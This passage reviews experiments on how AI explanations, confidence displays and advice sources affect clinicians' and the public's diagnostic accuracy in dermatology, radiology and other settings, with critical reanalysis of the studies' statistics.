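The study's preprint, by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, describes two experiments with photographs of skin. (This is a different team from Xu, Gao and colleagues, who edited medical questions.) In one, 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience typed their top three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. In the other, 623 members of the public decided whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each participant saw one of four displays:

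| Display | What it added to the photograph |
|---|---|
| Prediction only | A diagnosis and the model's confidence in it |
| Heat map | Colours over the areas that contributed to the prediction |
| Similar images | Three other photographs with the diagnosis that the model had predicted |
| Text | Short reasons from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model since superseded |

The diagnoses came from image classifiers that the researchers had trained. The physicians' experiment mainly used DenseNet-121, an older neural network. GPT-4V only received each diagnosis, right or wrong, and wrote reasons for it.

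The researchers chose photographs so that the AI would be right 10 times out of 12 for the public and about 79% of the time for physicians. In testing, the physicians' model averaged only about 48% across the four diseases that made up most of the experiment. The selection therefore made the model look more accurate than it was, and a clinic that installed it would see many more mistakes.

About half of the participants diagnosed each photograph before seeing the advice, and the others saw the advice first. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports figures from the published version, and these match the preprint's.

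### Physicians made little use of right advice

Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. They had no medical history and couldn't examine the patient, which would make anyone worse at recognising Lyme disease, one of the four main conditions. With the AI's advice, their accuracy rose by 21.5 percentage points on average. The estimated gains for each display were:

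| Display | First diagnosis right | Any of the three diagnoses right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +25.8 points | +45.0 points |
| Heat map | +21.6 | +48.8 |
| Similar images | +21.0 | +43.8 |
| Text | +17.7 | +36.9 |

Text came last in both columns, but the differences could easily be due to chance. For the first diagnosis, the 95% confidence interval for text compared with the prediction alone runs from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article about the study, Zewe reports that clinicians did best with only a prediction. That matches the averages in the first column, but heat maps did best in the second, so the experiment doesn't establish a ranking.

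In other experiments, doctors have been more accurate with explanations. Radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues did better with step-by-step text. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* found a modest gain among 76 dermatologists, whose average accuracy rose from 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations added. But 20 of the dermatologists did worse with the explanations, while 34 did better and 22 stayed the same.

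More strikingly, the physicians in Xu and colleagues' data made little use of the AI in any format. Copying its answer in every case would have made them right about 79% of the time. Their first diagnosis after seeing the advice was right about 33% of the time, so they can have ranked at most about two in five of the AI's correct predictions first.

Many of the others seem to have ended up in second or third place. The right diagnosis was in one of those two positions in 4.6% of cases before the advice (16.1% for any position, minus 11.5% for the first) and in about 27% afterwards. Most likely, physicians often kept their own diagnosis at the top and wrote the AI's underneath. If so, they were treating the advice as one more reason, roughly as Lange recommends. In this experiment, they would have been much more accurate if they had put the AI's diagnosis first, because the system was so much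 better at the task than they were.

### Text strengthened the effect of advice on the public

The public began at 69.7% and reached 75.8% with advice. The averages conceal large effects in opposite directions:

| Display | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
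| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

People followed the AI more with every type of explanation than with the prediction alone, and most with text. Text did not significantly change how often they followed right advice or how often they followed wrong advice, but it significantly widened the gap between the two rates (p = 0.032). We would expect this pattern if text made people more willing to agree with the AI but no better at judging when to agree.

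Whether such an effect is good or bad depends on how often the AI is right. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the overall change is:

change = a × (gain when right) − (1 − a) × (loss when wrong)

| AI's accuracy | Prediction only | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −3.0 points | −3.9 points |
| 75% | +2.8 | +4.8 |
| 83% (as in the experiment) | +4.7 | +7.7 |

On these figures, text gives better results than the bare prediction whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. This assumes that people would respond to advice in the same way however often the AI was wrong, which is doubtful, since most people would stop listening to a system that was wrong half the time. The calculation also counts all errors equally, but nearly all of the public's improvement came from recognising harmless moles as harmless, and their detection of melanoma hardly changed.

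The experiment may also have given text an unusual advantage. The researchers first taught members of the public a standard melanoma checklist, with signs such as asymmetry and an irregular border, and told GPT-4V to follow the same checklist. Someone who had just learned that asymmetry was a warning sign would then read that a mole was asymmetrical, whereas someone shown a heat map had to work out what was wrong with the coloured area.

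### Did physicians resist wrong advice?

When the AI was wrong, none of the displays changed the physicians' accuracy much. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians relied on their own training. Xu says in Zewe's article that "a bad explanation gets caught" because clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind.

But accuracy can't fall below zero, so physicians who were right 11.5% of the time could lose at most 11.5 percentage points, even if they copied every mistake. The public could have lost about 70. Each physician saw an average of about 2.5 wrong predictions, so if those photographs were as easy as the rest, at most three in ten physicians had even one correct answer that a wrong prediction could change.

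Accuracy also doesn't show most of the deference that could have happened among physicians. Suppose a physician looks at a photograph of Lyme disease and types "ringworm". The AI wrongly predicts pityriasis rosea, a harmless rash, and the physician switches to that. This is overreliance, but the physician's accuracy stays the same because both answers are wrong. Members of the public couldn't switch between wrong answers like this because they had only two options, so when the AI was wrong, any wrong answer they gave matched the AI's.

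A better test would compare how often physicians typed the AI's wrong diagnosis before seeing any advice and after seeing the AI's. Xu and colleagues collected the typed answers, so someone could run this test on the existing data.

Even a low count wouldn't necessarily show that physicians can spot errors, because they also didn't choose most of the AI's correct predictions as their first choice. A physician who ignored the AI completely would never be misled by it. Physicians with text may simply have followed the AI less, since they also gained least when it was right, an estimated 10 points less than those with only a prediction, though this difference wasn't significant either.

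The sample also has a smaller problem. The researchers recruited physicians partly through online medical platforms, and the preprint's statistical tables have a row for physicians under 18, so at least one participant must have mistyped their age or not been a physician.

To address the difference in difficulty between the two experiments, Xu and colleagues gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students seemed to rely on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's university department, Columbia DBMI, goes further and claims that resilience "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience". Among the physicians, however, years of experience had no significant effect on how much the advice changed their accuracy. This result doesn't support the claim, but it doesn't disprove it either,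 because the analysis combined right and wrong advice.

### Clinicians who had more to lose

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to decide whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. Without AI help, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports 457 participants, a mix of hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, which dates the survey to 2022 and early 2023, reports 572.

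The AI rated how likely each disease was from the patient's chest X-ray. Half of the clinicians saw only the ratings, and the other half also saw heat maps. With a reasonably accurate model, the ratings alone raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 points, and the ratings with heat maps raised it by 4.4.

The researchers also built deliberately biased models, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw the biased models' predictions, and the heat maps did not help them recover. The tasks and participants were too different for a direct comparison with the skin experiment, but this result is a good reason to doubt that clinical training generally protects people from wrong advice.

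The result also suggests that explanations are an unreliable safety check. The biased model's heat maps faithfully highlighted the bones, whose density the model was using to estimate the patient's age. Pneumonia is in the lungs, so colour over the collarbones should be nearly as clear a warning as the eyeball in CHAI's brain scan. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

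One reason may be that a heat map shows only a location. To catch this error, a clinician would have to notice the bright bones, not dismiss them as imprecision in the map, and realise that the model might be measuring age. In the University of Michigan's article, Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation itself and what it is communicating.

A clearer format might not have solved the problem. A bar chart with "age 84, +40 points" at the top would have been much easier to read, but older people do get pneumonia more often, so a doctor might have accepted it without question. The heat map highlighted an area that was plainly in the wrong place, and the clinicians who saw it were still misled. The FDA's condition that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation is of little use if they can review it and still follow a model this crude.

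### Exposing an error or making a case for it

In the skin experiments, two of the formats had almost no chance of exposing an error, because of how the researchers built them.

The similar images always had the diagnosis the AI predicted, so they could only support its advice, like the typical images in the X-ray experiment with 220 physicians. If the AI mistook a mole for a melanoma, the screen showed three melanomas, whereas an ordinary search might have returned two moles and one melanoma. A careful user might still notice that the three melanomas looked nothing like the photograph, but the labels would not help them spot the mistake.

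GPT-4V had even less freedom to disagree. The prompt stated that the image "is diagnosed as" a particular disease. Its instructions were to explain the reason, list only criteria GPT-4V was certain of, and add nothing else. A model that follows those instructions will leave out doubts and evidence for a different diagnosis. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may have encouraged a confident tone. The results therefore show how people respond to a one-sided case for the AI's answer. Text that weighed the evidence on both sides might have quite different effects.

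An explanation can mislead without containing anything false. In one example, the photograph showed a dysplastic naevus, a mole that looks unusual but isn't a melanoma. The classifier labelled it a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Moles like this often are lopsided, so a clinician who checked the sentence against the photograph might well confirm it, which would make the wrong diagnosis more convincing. The researchers found that GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see.

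Three dermatologists rated how correct and informative each explanation was, which gives some evidence of whether quality mattered to members of the public. When the AI was wrong and the explanation was good, people who saw text lost about 12 points more than people who saw heat maps. When the AI was right and the explanation was poor, people who saw text gained about 11 points more than those who saw heat maps and 9 points more than those who saw similar images. Text therefore persuaded people even when it was poor, and good text could worsen the effect of an AI mistake. The researchers made many comparisons, so the exact figures may not be reliable, but the first result resembles what Kayser and colleagues found with chest X-rays.

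Developers could give each format a better chance of exposing errors by searching for similar images without filtering them by diagnosis, and by asking the language model for the strongest evidence against the prediction as well as for it. The paediatricians in Schoonderwoerd and colleagues' study rated evidence against a diagnosis as highly as evidence for it. Developers would have to test whether including evidence against a diagnosis helps, since GPT-4's arguments against the alternatives in Spitzer and colleagues' differential lists may have made its wrong first choice look stronger.

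### Seeing the advice first

On the invented ward, the alert may reach the doctor before she has seen the patient. In experiments that measure weight of advice, participants assess the case before they see the recommendation. If an early recommendation shapes how a doctor sees the patient, these experiments could underestimate how much she would defer to it in practice.

Xu and colleagues tested this by varying when participants saw the AI's advice. In the advice-first groups, participants saw the photograph and the advice together, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the advice hidden. The researchers counted people as "deferential" if they were right only on photographs that the AI had got right. Among physicians who saw text, the share of deferential participants was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first, the largest increase for any display. Columbia DBMI's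 article presents this as the condition in which physicians' resistance was weakest.

Random assignment to eight groups would put about 19 physicians in each, so the 19-point rise represents about four people and is less alarming than it sounds. Xu and colleagues give no confidence interval for the rise when they discuss it. The average increase among the public was 8.4 points and wasn't significant, although those groups were about four times as large.

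The definition of "deferential" also works badly for physicians. Take someone who never looks at the AI's advice and is right 11.5% of the time. If the AI is wrong about two photographs, the chance that this person is also wrong about both is:

0.885 × 0.885 ≈ 0.78

About 78% of physicians who ignored the AI entirely could receive the label. For members of the public, who were right about 70% of the time, the figure is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. The label therefore mostly measures inaccuracy in physicians, although it measures deference reasonably well in the public.

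This affects two of the study's other conclusions. Xu and colleagues report that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice, and infer that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but less accurate people would be more likely to be labelled deferential even if they never deferred. The same problem affects the finding that a higher proportion of medical students than physicians were deferential.

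By the end of the second round, the order of diagnosis and advice made no significant difference to overall accuracy in either experiment. For physicians, the estimated difference was 2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 9.1 points worse to 5.0 points better when participants diagnosed first. The preprint doesn't make the direction of this comparison entirely clear, but the interval includes zero either way. The abstract claims that advice-first participants did worse when the AI was wrong, but following the AI could have helped them enough on the photographs it got right to offset this.

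Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. This seems sensible for a dermatology clinic, where it takes a few seconds and did not detectably reduce accuracy. It is harder to do with an alert, which is meant to get a doctor to look at a patient she wasn't thinking about. The software could show that the patient needs a review and hold back the 30% estimate and the reasons until she has entered her own estimate, although a doctor with several alerts waiting might type any number to get past the screen.

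### Confidence and accuracy

One apparent advantage of text was that physicians' confidence better reflected their accuracy. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without AI, a significant difference (p = 0.018). When the AI was wrong, physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy better with text than with the other displays. Among the public, however, text made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

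Xu and colleagues call this better calibration, but a correlation measures something slightly different. Take three physicians:

| Physician | Average confidence | How often right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 20% |
| C | 90% | 30% |

The correlation between confidence and accuracy is 1 here, but every physician is overconfident by 60 points, so a patient would be unwise to rely on how sure any of them sounded. To measure calibration, the researchers would have to compare the levels of confidence and accuracy.

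The correlation for text also comes from a few dozen physicians at most. The result for wrong advice is especially fragile, because so few physicians were right about any of those photographs that a handful of people could produce the whole pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians were wary of the text and so thought harder. If that were the reason, we might expect their diagnoses to have improved more than those of physicians with other displays, but they improved least.

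## Do explanations change how certain a recommendation seems?

The alert in the invented ward example gives the woman's risk as 30% but doesn't show how uncertain that estimate is. Suppose the software could also calculate a range, and it was 15% to 45%. Her risk could then be below the 20% that triggers the alert. None of the four explanations shows this uncertainty, and any of them could make the 30% seem more certain than it is.

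### Three kinds of uncertainty

| What is uncertain | For the woman with pneumonia | What would reduce the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Her outcome | About 30 in 100 patients like her deteriorate, and nobody knows whether she will | New information about her |
| The model's estimate | The right figure might be 15% or 45% | More patients in the training data |
| The explanation | Another method might give her breathing rate +4 instead of +7 | A decision about what the scores should measure |

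An estimate can be precise even when the outcome is very uncertain. If the model had learned from millions of similar patients, the range might be 29% to 31%, and the doctor still wouldn't know whether this woman would deteriorate.

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that models should report a range for each estimate, which most don't. One way to calculate it is bootstrapping:

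1. The software draws patients at random from the training data until it has a new set of the same size. Some patients appear more than once and others not at all.
2. It trains a new model on this set in the same way as the original.
3. It records the new model's estimate for this woman.
4. After 1,000 rounds, it drops the 25 lowest and 25 highest estimates. The rest run from 15% to 45%.

Riley and colleagues calculated uncertainty ranges for individual patients' predicted risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. A model developed from 500 patients estimated one person's risk at 24%, with a range from about 8% to 58%. The ranges were much narrower for a model developed from 40,830 patients.

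How much a wide range matters depends on the decision. *A decomposition of Fisher’s information to inform sample size*, a 2025 paper, gives the example of statins, which doctors typically consider when a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease reaches 10%. A range of 30% to 95% is very wide but lies entirely above that threshold, so the decision is the same throughout, whereas a narrower range of 5% to 30% crosses the threshold and leaves the decision open. The ward patient's range also crosses the threshold for action.

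An alert could reasonably leave the range out. The 30% already expresses uncertainty about what will happen, and Riley and colleagues accept that a range may often complicate a conversation with a patient unnecessarily. They also use the best estimate to guide what to do now, and the range to help decide whether to get more information first. On a ward, getting more information may only require going to the bedside, which the alert should prompt anyway, so leaving out the range probably does less harm there than it would before a biopsy.

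Allowing for uncertainty can change the best estimate too. In one of Riley and colleagues' examples, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer was at least 5%. The model's equation gives a risk of 5.1%, but the average of the bootstrap estimates is 4.7%, which would lead him to decline the biopsy.

Even this range omits some uncertainty, because every retrained model repeats the developers' original choices. *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, a 2019 study of cardiovascular risk in England, found that different choices about the inputs, missing data and trends over time considerably changed individual patients' estimates. The usual measures of model performance didn't show this. Depending on the model, 3.8 million people could be wrongly classed as needing a statin.

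### What each format can express

A feature attribution has no error range. The woman's scores add up to exactly 20 points, the gap between the ward's average of 10% and her 30%. If a retrained model put her at 15% or 45%, the scores would add up to 5 or 35 points instead, assuming the average stayed the same. The individual scores could also change a lot, and some might change sign. The chart on her doctor's screen shows none of this, and its exact total may make the estimate look more precise.

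A counterfactual shows how far a patient is from the threshold, but that distance doesn't measure the probability of error. If only a large drop in both oxygen and breathing rate would have prevented the alert, a doctor may conclude that the alert is probably right. Yet a mistyped oxygen reading could produce a wrong estimate that is far above 20%. The counterfactual also describes only one model. If one in ten of the retrained models put the woman below 20%, those models would not have triggered the alert even with her actual readings.

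Similar past cases show uncertainty about the outcome well, as long as the software hasn't chosen them to match the prediction, but they are a poor guide to the uncertainty of the model's estimate. If three of ten similar patients had the outcome, a standard 95% range for the rate is about 11% to 60%. That range is based on only ten patients, whereas the model learned from many more.

Showing how similar the ten past patients are to this woman would help, because software that always shows the ten nearest will show ten even when none is a close match. Riley and colleagues point out that estimates are less certain for people with unusual combinations of characteristics. If even the nearest patients were very different from her, the doctor would have a reason to doubt the 30%.

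A written rationale can describe all three kinds of uncertainty, but its hedges may have nothing behind them. A template could insert the calculated range. A language model might write "may" or "likely" because medical writing is full of such words, and use them as often in right answers as in wrong ones. The hedge can also apply to something else. "Her oxygen need may be rising" expresses doubt about a trend, not about the 30%. (Physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy better with text in Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, but GPT-4V's instructions left it little room to hedge.)

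*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may also ignore accurate information about uncertainty if it is too complex or inconsistent, and treat the output as simply correct or incorrect.

### Displayed confidence and breast scans

Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied how displaying the AI's confidence affected 28 American clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists. The clinicians classified breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. The AI combined two older kinds of neural network, one to outline suspicious areas and one to make the diagnosis. It was trained on a dataset of only 780 images and was right 81% of the time.

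Everyone went through the same five stages in the same order, with ten images in each:

| Stage | What the clinicians saw |
|---|---|
| 1 | The scan alone |
| 2 | The scan and the AI's diagnosis |
| 3 | The same, with a probability for each of the three diagnoses |
| 4 | The same, with the suspected tumour highlighted |
| 5 | The same, with high- and low-confidence areas marked |

The stages varied the amount of detail, so the experiment doesn't compare the four explanation formats. "Confidence" here meant the highest of the three probabilities, and the researchers counted 90% or more as high. This number describes uncertainty about the diagnosis, but it has no range around it to show how uncertain the model's estimate is.

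The results below are compared with stage 2, which showed no probabilities. An asterisk marks a significant difference, and ratings were out of 5.

| Measure | Low confidence shown | High confidence shown |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | −0.16* | +0.10 |
| Agreement rating | −0.19* | +0.11 |
| Time per image | +0.13* | −0.01 |

The stage 2 average was 0.26, though the paper doesn't give the unit of time. If the figures are plain durations, clinicians took about 50% longer when the confidence was low.

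According to the paper's abstract, high confidence scores "substantially increased trust" and led to overreliance. The results don't support this. Neither trust (p = 0.169) nor agreement (p = 0.121) rose significantly, and overreliance should have raised agreement. It is better supported that clinicians were slightly more cautious when the score was low, but the score may not have caused this. The model probably gave low probabilities to the harder scans, which would make a radiologist hesitate anyway, and the researchers didn't vary the score shown for a given scan.

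The evidence for overreliance was a fall in accuracy, but those figures may contain a mistake. The paper reports a significant fall of 1.5 percentage points when the displayed confidence was high (p = 0.020) and a non-significant fall of 8.7 points when it was low (p = 0.675). For both to be correct, the second estimate would have to be about 30 times less precise than the first, yet the two estimates are about equally precise on the other three measures. They would be about equally precise here too if someone had swapped the two falls in the table. In that case, accuracy fell by 8.7 points when the displayed confidence was high, a much more serious result. It still wouldn't show that the displayed number caused the fall, because the scans differed.

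Extra detail did not significantly change how mentally demanding clinicians found the task. Stress was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale at stage 4 than at stage 2 (p = 0.015), but the increases at stages 3 and 5 were smaller and not significant. Tiredness could have contributed because the stages came in a fixed order, but it would not explain why stress fell at stage 5.

More information can also make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, 16 clinicians were significantly more confident with the tool than without it (p = 0.018), but not significantly more accurate. Because the comparison was with no tool at all, it can't show how much of the extra confidence came from the explanations. The paper approvingly describes the tool as letting clinicians "decouple their confidence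 from the model's raw accuracy", but this is poor calibration unless they were underconfident to begin with.

### Explaining why an estimate is uncertain

Software can also show which inputs make a prediction uncertain. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, do this with a second network, which tries to rebuild the patient's inputs from the condensed version that the prediction model uses. It usually does this badly for patients unlike those in the training data. The uncertainty score is:

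uncertainty = Σ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| × wⱼ

- xⱼ is one of the patient's inputs, and x̂ⱼ is the rebuilt version.
- wⱼ is that input's share of the feature attributions, ignoring plus and minus signs.
- Σ means adding up over all the inputs.

In one example, a model wrongly predicted that a 71-year-old man had lung cancer. The uncertainty was 0.916, and 0.48 of it came from the input "Smoker". An oncologist responded that doctors needed to know how much he smoked, not just whether he did. That is a sensible next question, but this reason for the uncertainty came from the oncologist. The calculation shows only that the network rebuilt an influential input badly.

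Wang and colleagues also asked five medical experts about nine images of blood cells. The experts first saw the model's prediction with an uncertainty score, and then an explanation of the uncertainty. Before seeing the explanation, they agreed with the model in 12 of the 30 answers about wrong predictions. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance. But half of those 30 answers were about predictions with a low uncertainty score, so some of the experts who agreed may have been using the score as intended. Nobody judged the images without a score, so we can't tell from this study whether the scores helped.

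The explanations tended to raise the experts' confidence in right predictions and lower it in wrong ones with high uncertainty scores. For wrong predictions with low uncertainty scores, the effect was mixed. Confidence rose in four of those 15 answers, and each time the expert said the explanation matched their own reasons for being unsure. The experts seem to have trusted these predictions more because the explanations reflected their own doubts.

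### When explanations disagree

Two explanations of the same prediction can conflict even when the prediction is right, as the two sets of scores for fever and paracetamol did. They conflict because the methods measure different things, which is not in itself a reason to doubt the model.

There is also reason to doubt some explanations themselves. *Explainability agreement between dermatologists and five visual explanations techniques*, a 2023 study of a melanoma classifier, found that most of the techniques failed to pick out the borders of lesions, which doctors often use in diagnosis. Only Grad-CAM did well. But a heat map that highlights the border may still be a poor explanation. The paper cites research showing that many heat maps don't depend on what the model has learned and often just trace edges in the image. A dermatologist could easily mistake such a map for expert reasoning.

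*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* tested how clinicians respond to conflicting explanations. In 2024, researchers interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about software that predicts deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each of two patients, the participants saw the top three factors from each of two attribution methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but the second method didn't list that sign. For the other patient, both methods listed the sign that had triggered the alarm but ranked it differently.

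Participants didn't consider the conflict a major concern as long as the alert was accurate, and few saw it as a reason to doubt the model. Twelve of the 14 said that an explanation should prompt a review of the patient alongside other information. One senior doctor said that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion, but also worried that information out of context could be enough "to make me less certain".

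Some participants judged the explanations by their own view of the patient. Seven wanted explanations that fitted how they already thought, and a neonatal doctor preferred the second method because "it fits with my ground truth". It is unclear which patient the doctor meant, but for one patient the second method had missed the sign that triggered the alarm. Six participants wanted the system to show how certain it was or whether it might be biased, and one asked for "shades of confidence" instead of a single score.

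These numbers count who raised a point in an open conversation, so they don't show how many people agreed with it. Both alerts were also correct, so it was safe to overlook the conflict. With a false alarm, an explanation that didn't fit might have been a useful warning, and a clinician who chose the explanation that matched her own view could have missed it.

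## Does authority come from the explanation or from its source?

The intensive-care staff who saw two conflicting explanations mostly weren't bothered, because the alert itself was accurate. Clinicians may follow a system because of its reputation and pay little attention to its reasons. But reputation alone can't explain why people have followed the same advice more often with some explanations than with others.

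### Why a doctor might follow bad advice

Suppose the woman with pneumonia is recovering and the 30% estimate is badly wrong. Her doctor sends her to intensive care anyway. The doctor might have done so because:

- The explanation persuaded her. She read that the patient's oxygen need was rising, and it sounded right.
- She respects the source. She has heard that the software outperforms specialists, and would have acted on the bare 30%.
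- She didn't know enough to object. It is her first week on the ward, and she has little idea how such patients usually do.

Strictly speaking, perceived authority means only respect for the source. A doctor who finds the rationale convincing is responding to evidence, even if that evidence is bad. A doctor who can't judge the case may have little respect for the software but follow it because they have nothing better to go on.

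The authority of an explanation and the authority of its source can overlap. Software that gives reasons may look more competent, so an explanation could increase respect for the source even if nobody reads it closely. Cabitza (2023) describes a "white-box paradox", in which a clear, persuasive explanation misleads the people it was meant to help.

Many studies can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of its source. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, published in 2026, 20 physicians predicted outcomes for patients with lung cancer, first alone and then with a model's predictions and SHAP scores. When they predicted whether the disease would come under control, their sensitivity (the share of positive cases they caught) rose from 72% to 87%. The prediction, the scores, the model's reputation or a second look at the case could have caused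 the rise.

A better experiment would vary each possible cause at random and include wrong advice:

| What researchers would vary | Possible versions |
|---|---|
| The explanation | None, placebo text or real reasons |
| The source's stated record | "As accurate as a specialist" or "right 60% of the time" |
| The clinician's knowledge | A short lesson on this illness or on an unrelated one |

Comparing explanations with placebo text would again test whether the reasons matter or any text would do. If clinicians follow advice because they respect its source, they should follow it more when told that the source has a better track record. If they follow it because they lack knowledge, they should follow it less after being taught the relevant material. None of the experiments below varied all three factors, but several varied one or two.

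### The same advice under two names

*Do as AI say*, the 2021 experiment with deliberately wrong advice, varied only the stated source of the advice. It recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who had less expertise in reading chest X-rays. Each participant diagnosed eight patients with the help of advice written by human experts. About half were told the advice came from "CHEST-AI", and the rest were told it came from "Dr. S. Johnson", an experienced radiologist. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two.

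For the two wrong cases, the researchers counted any disagreement with the advice as a correct answer, so their figures show directly how often physicians accepted it:

| Response to the two pieces of wrong advice | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted both | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Accepted one | 44.2% | 40.9% |
| Rejected both | 28.3% | 17.3% |

Radiologists accepted about 50% of the wrong advice and the other physicians about 62%. The difference fits the idea that people defer partly because they don't know enough to object. But a lack of general expertise can't be the whole reason, because radiologists know a great deal about X-rays and still accepted half of the wrong advice. The experiment had no condition without advice, and some physicians might have made the same mistakes on their own.

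The stated source of the advice did not significantly affect accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice about half a point lower on a 7-point scale when it supposedly came from the AI, but they still used it.

The source may still matter. The researchers told participants that CHEST-AI and Dr Johnson each performed as well as experts in the field, and they didn't test a source with a poor record. The advice also came with written findings from the X-ray, and the researchers made up plausible findings to support the wrong diagnoses. Physicians may have accepted the mistakes because of those findings, whoever had supposedly written them.

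Clinicians in the palliative-care experiment by Bruun and colleagues did respond to the label, giving more weight to a survival estimate when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The results may differ because a small shift in judgement can change a numerical estimate but often isn't enough to change a decision to accept or reject a diagnosis.

### Adding arrows to the X-ray

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used the same patients and the same two names, but added an explanation to half of the cases, using arrows to mark the part of the X-ray the diagnosis was based on. The participants were 106 radiologists and 117 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. All the advice was correct, so answering accurately meant agreeing with it.

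Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among the non-radiologists (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues emphasise the benefit to non-radiologists, but the gains are fairly close, and their main analysis didn't test the difference between them. Radiologists also had less room to improve, since they were already right about nine times out of ten.

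The results for the whole sample allow a rough comparison of explanation and source. This table shows the odds of a correct diagnosis, relative to advice from the human without arrows:

| | Human label | AI label |
|---|---|---|
| No arrows | 1 | 2.10 |
| Arrows | 2.30 | 2.75 |

Adding arrows to the human's advice more than doubled the odds, and so did changing the label to AI. If the two effects had been independent, doing both would have multiplied the odds by 2.30 × 2.10, or 4.83. The estimate was only 2.75, as if arrows and a respected source were partly substitutes, with arrows mattering less to a doctor who had already accepted the diagnosis because of its source.

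The evidence for this result is weak. The difference between 2.75 and 4.83 was not significant (p = 0.139), and the analysis included only six patients after exclusions for technical problems and a normal X-ray. The AI label had no significant effect on accuracy in separate analyses of radiologists and non-radiologists.

Arrows, like the boxes in the experiment with 220 physicians, show people where to look, which gives them a reason to agree that has little to do with authority. To test whether arrows also make doctors defer, the researchers would have needed some that pointed to a harmless shadow in support of a wrong diagnosis.

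### A trusted score and a less trusted AI

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared AI advice with the Modified Centor score, which doctors already know well. The score estimates the chance of strep throat from the patient's age and four signs and symptoms, such as fever. Organisations including the American College of Physicians endorse it.

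The participants were 121 American clinicians who saw patients by telehealth: 48 physicians, 60 physician assistants and 13 nurse practitioners. Each judged four patients from a description, a photograph of the throat and the Centor score. They then judged four different patients with advice from an AI system. There was no working model, because the researchers had written the AI's answers themselves and made all of them right. They randomly assigned each clinician to one of three displays:

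- Accuracy figures showed how often the AI was supposedly right, next to the same figures for a rapid strep test.
- Feature attributions showed bars for redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and "strawberry tongue".
- Examples showed four other throats. Two looked similar and had the same diagnosis, and two had the opposite diagnosis.

An asterisk marks a significant difference from the Centor score. Trust and understanding are ratings out of 7.

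| | Centor score | Accuracy figures | Feature attributions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 121 | 39 | 39 | 43 |
| Patients with strep correctly identified | 10% | 62%* | 60%* | 62%* |
| Patients without strep correctly identified | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90%* |
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69%* | 63%* | 76%* |
| Trust | 4.95 | 4.65* | 4.62* | 4.82 |
| Understanding | 5.20 | 4.68* | 4.97 | 4.82* |
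| Patients without strep sent for a test | 30% | 45%* | 51%* | 40% |

When the AI's advice came with accuracy figures or feature attributions, clinicians trusted it less than the Centor score but agreed with it far more often. The researchers conclude that AI advice can influence people who consciously don't trust it.

Much of that contrast may come from how the researchers counted agreement. The AI's advice was "positive" or "negative", but the Centor score gave a likelihood of strep. For patients who had strep, that likelihood was between 11% and 17%. A clinician who believed it would answer "negative", and the researchers would count this as disagreeing with the score. Someone who trusted the score completely and answered "negative" for all four patients would agree with it only 50% of the time. The observed 42% agreement therefore isn't good evidence that clinicians ignored the score.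 The patients were also different, and the AI always came second.

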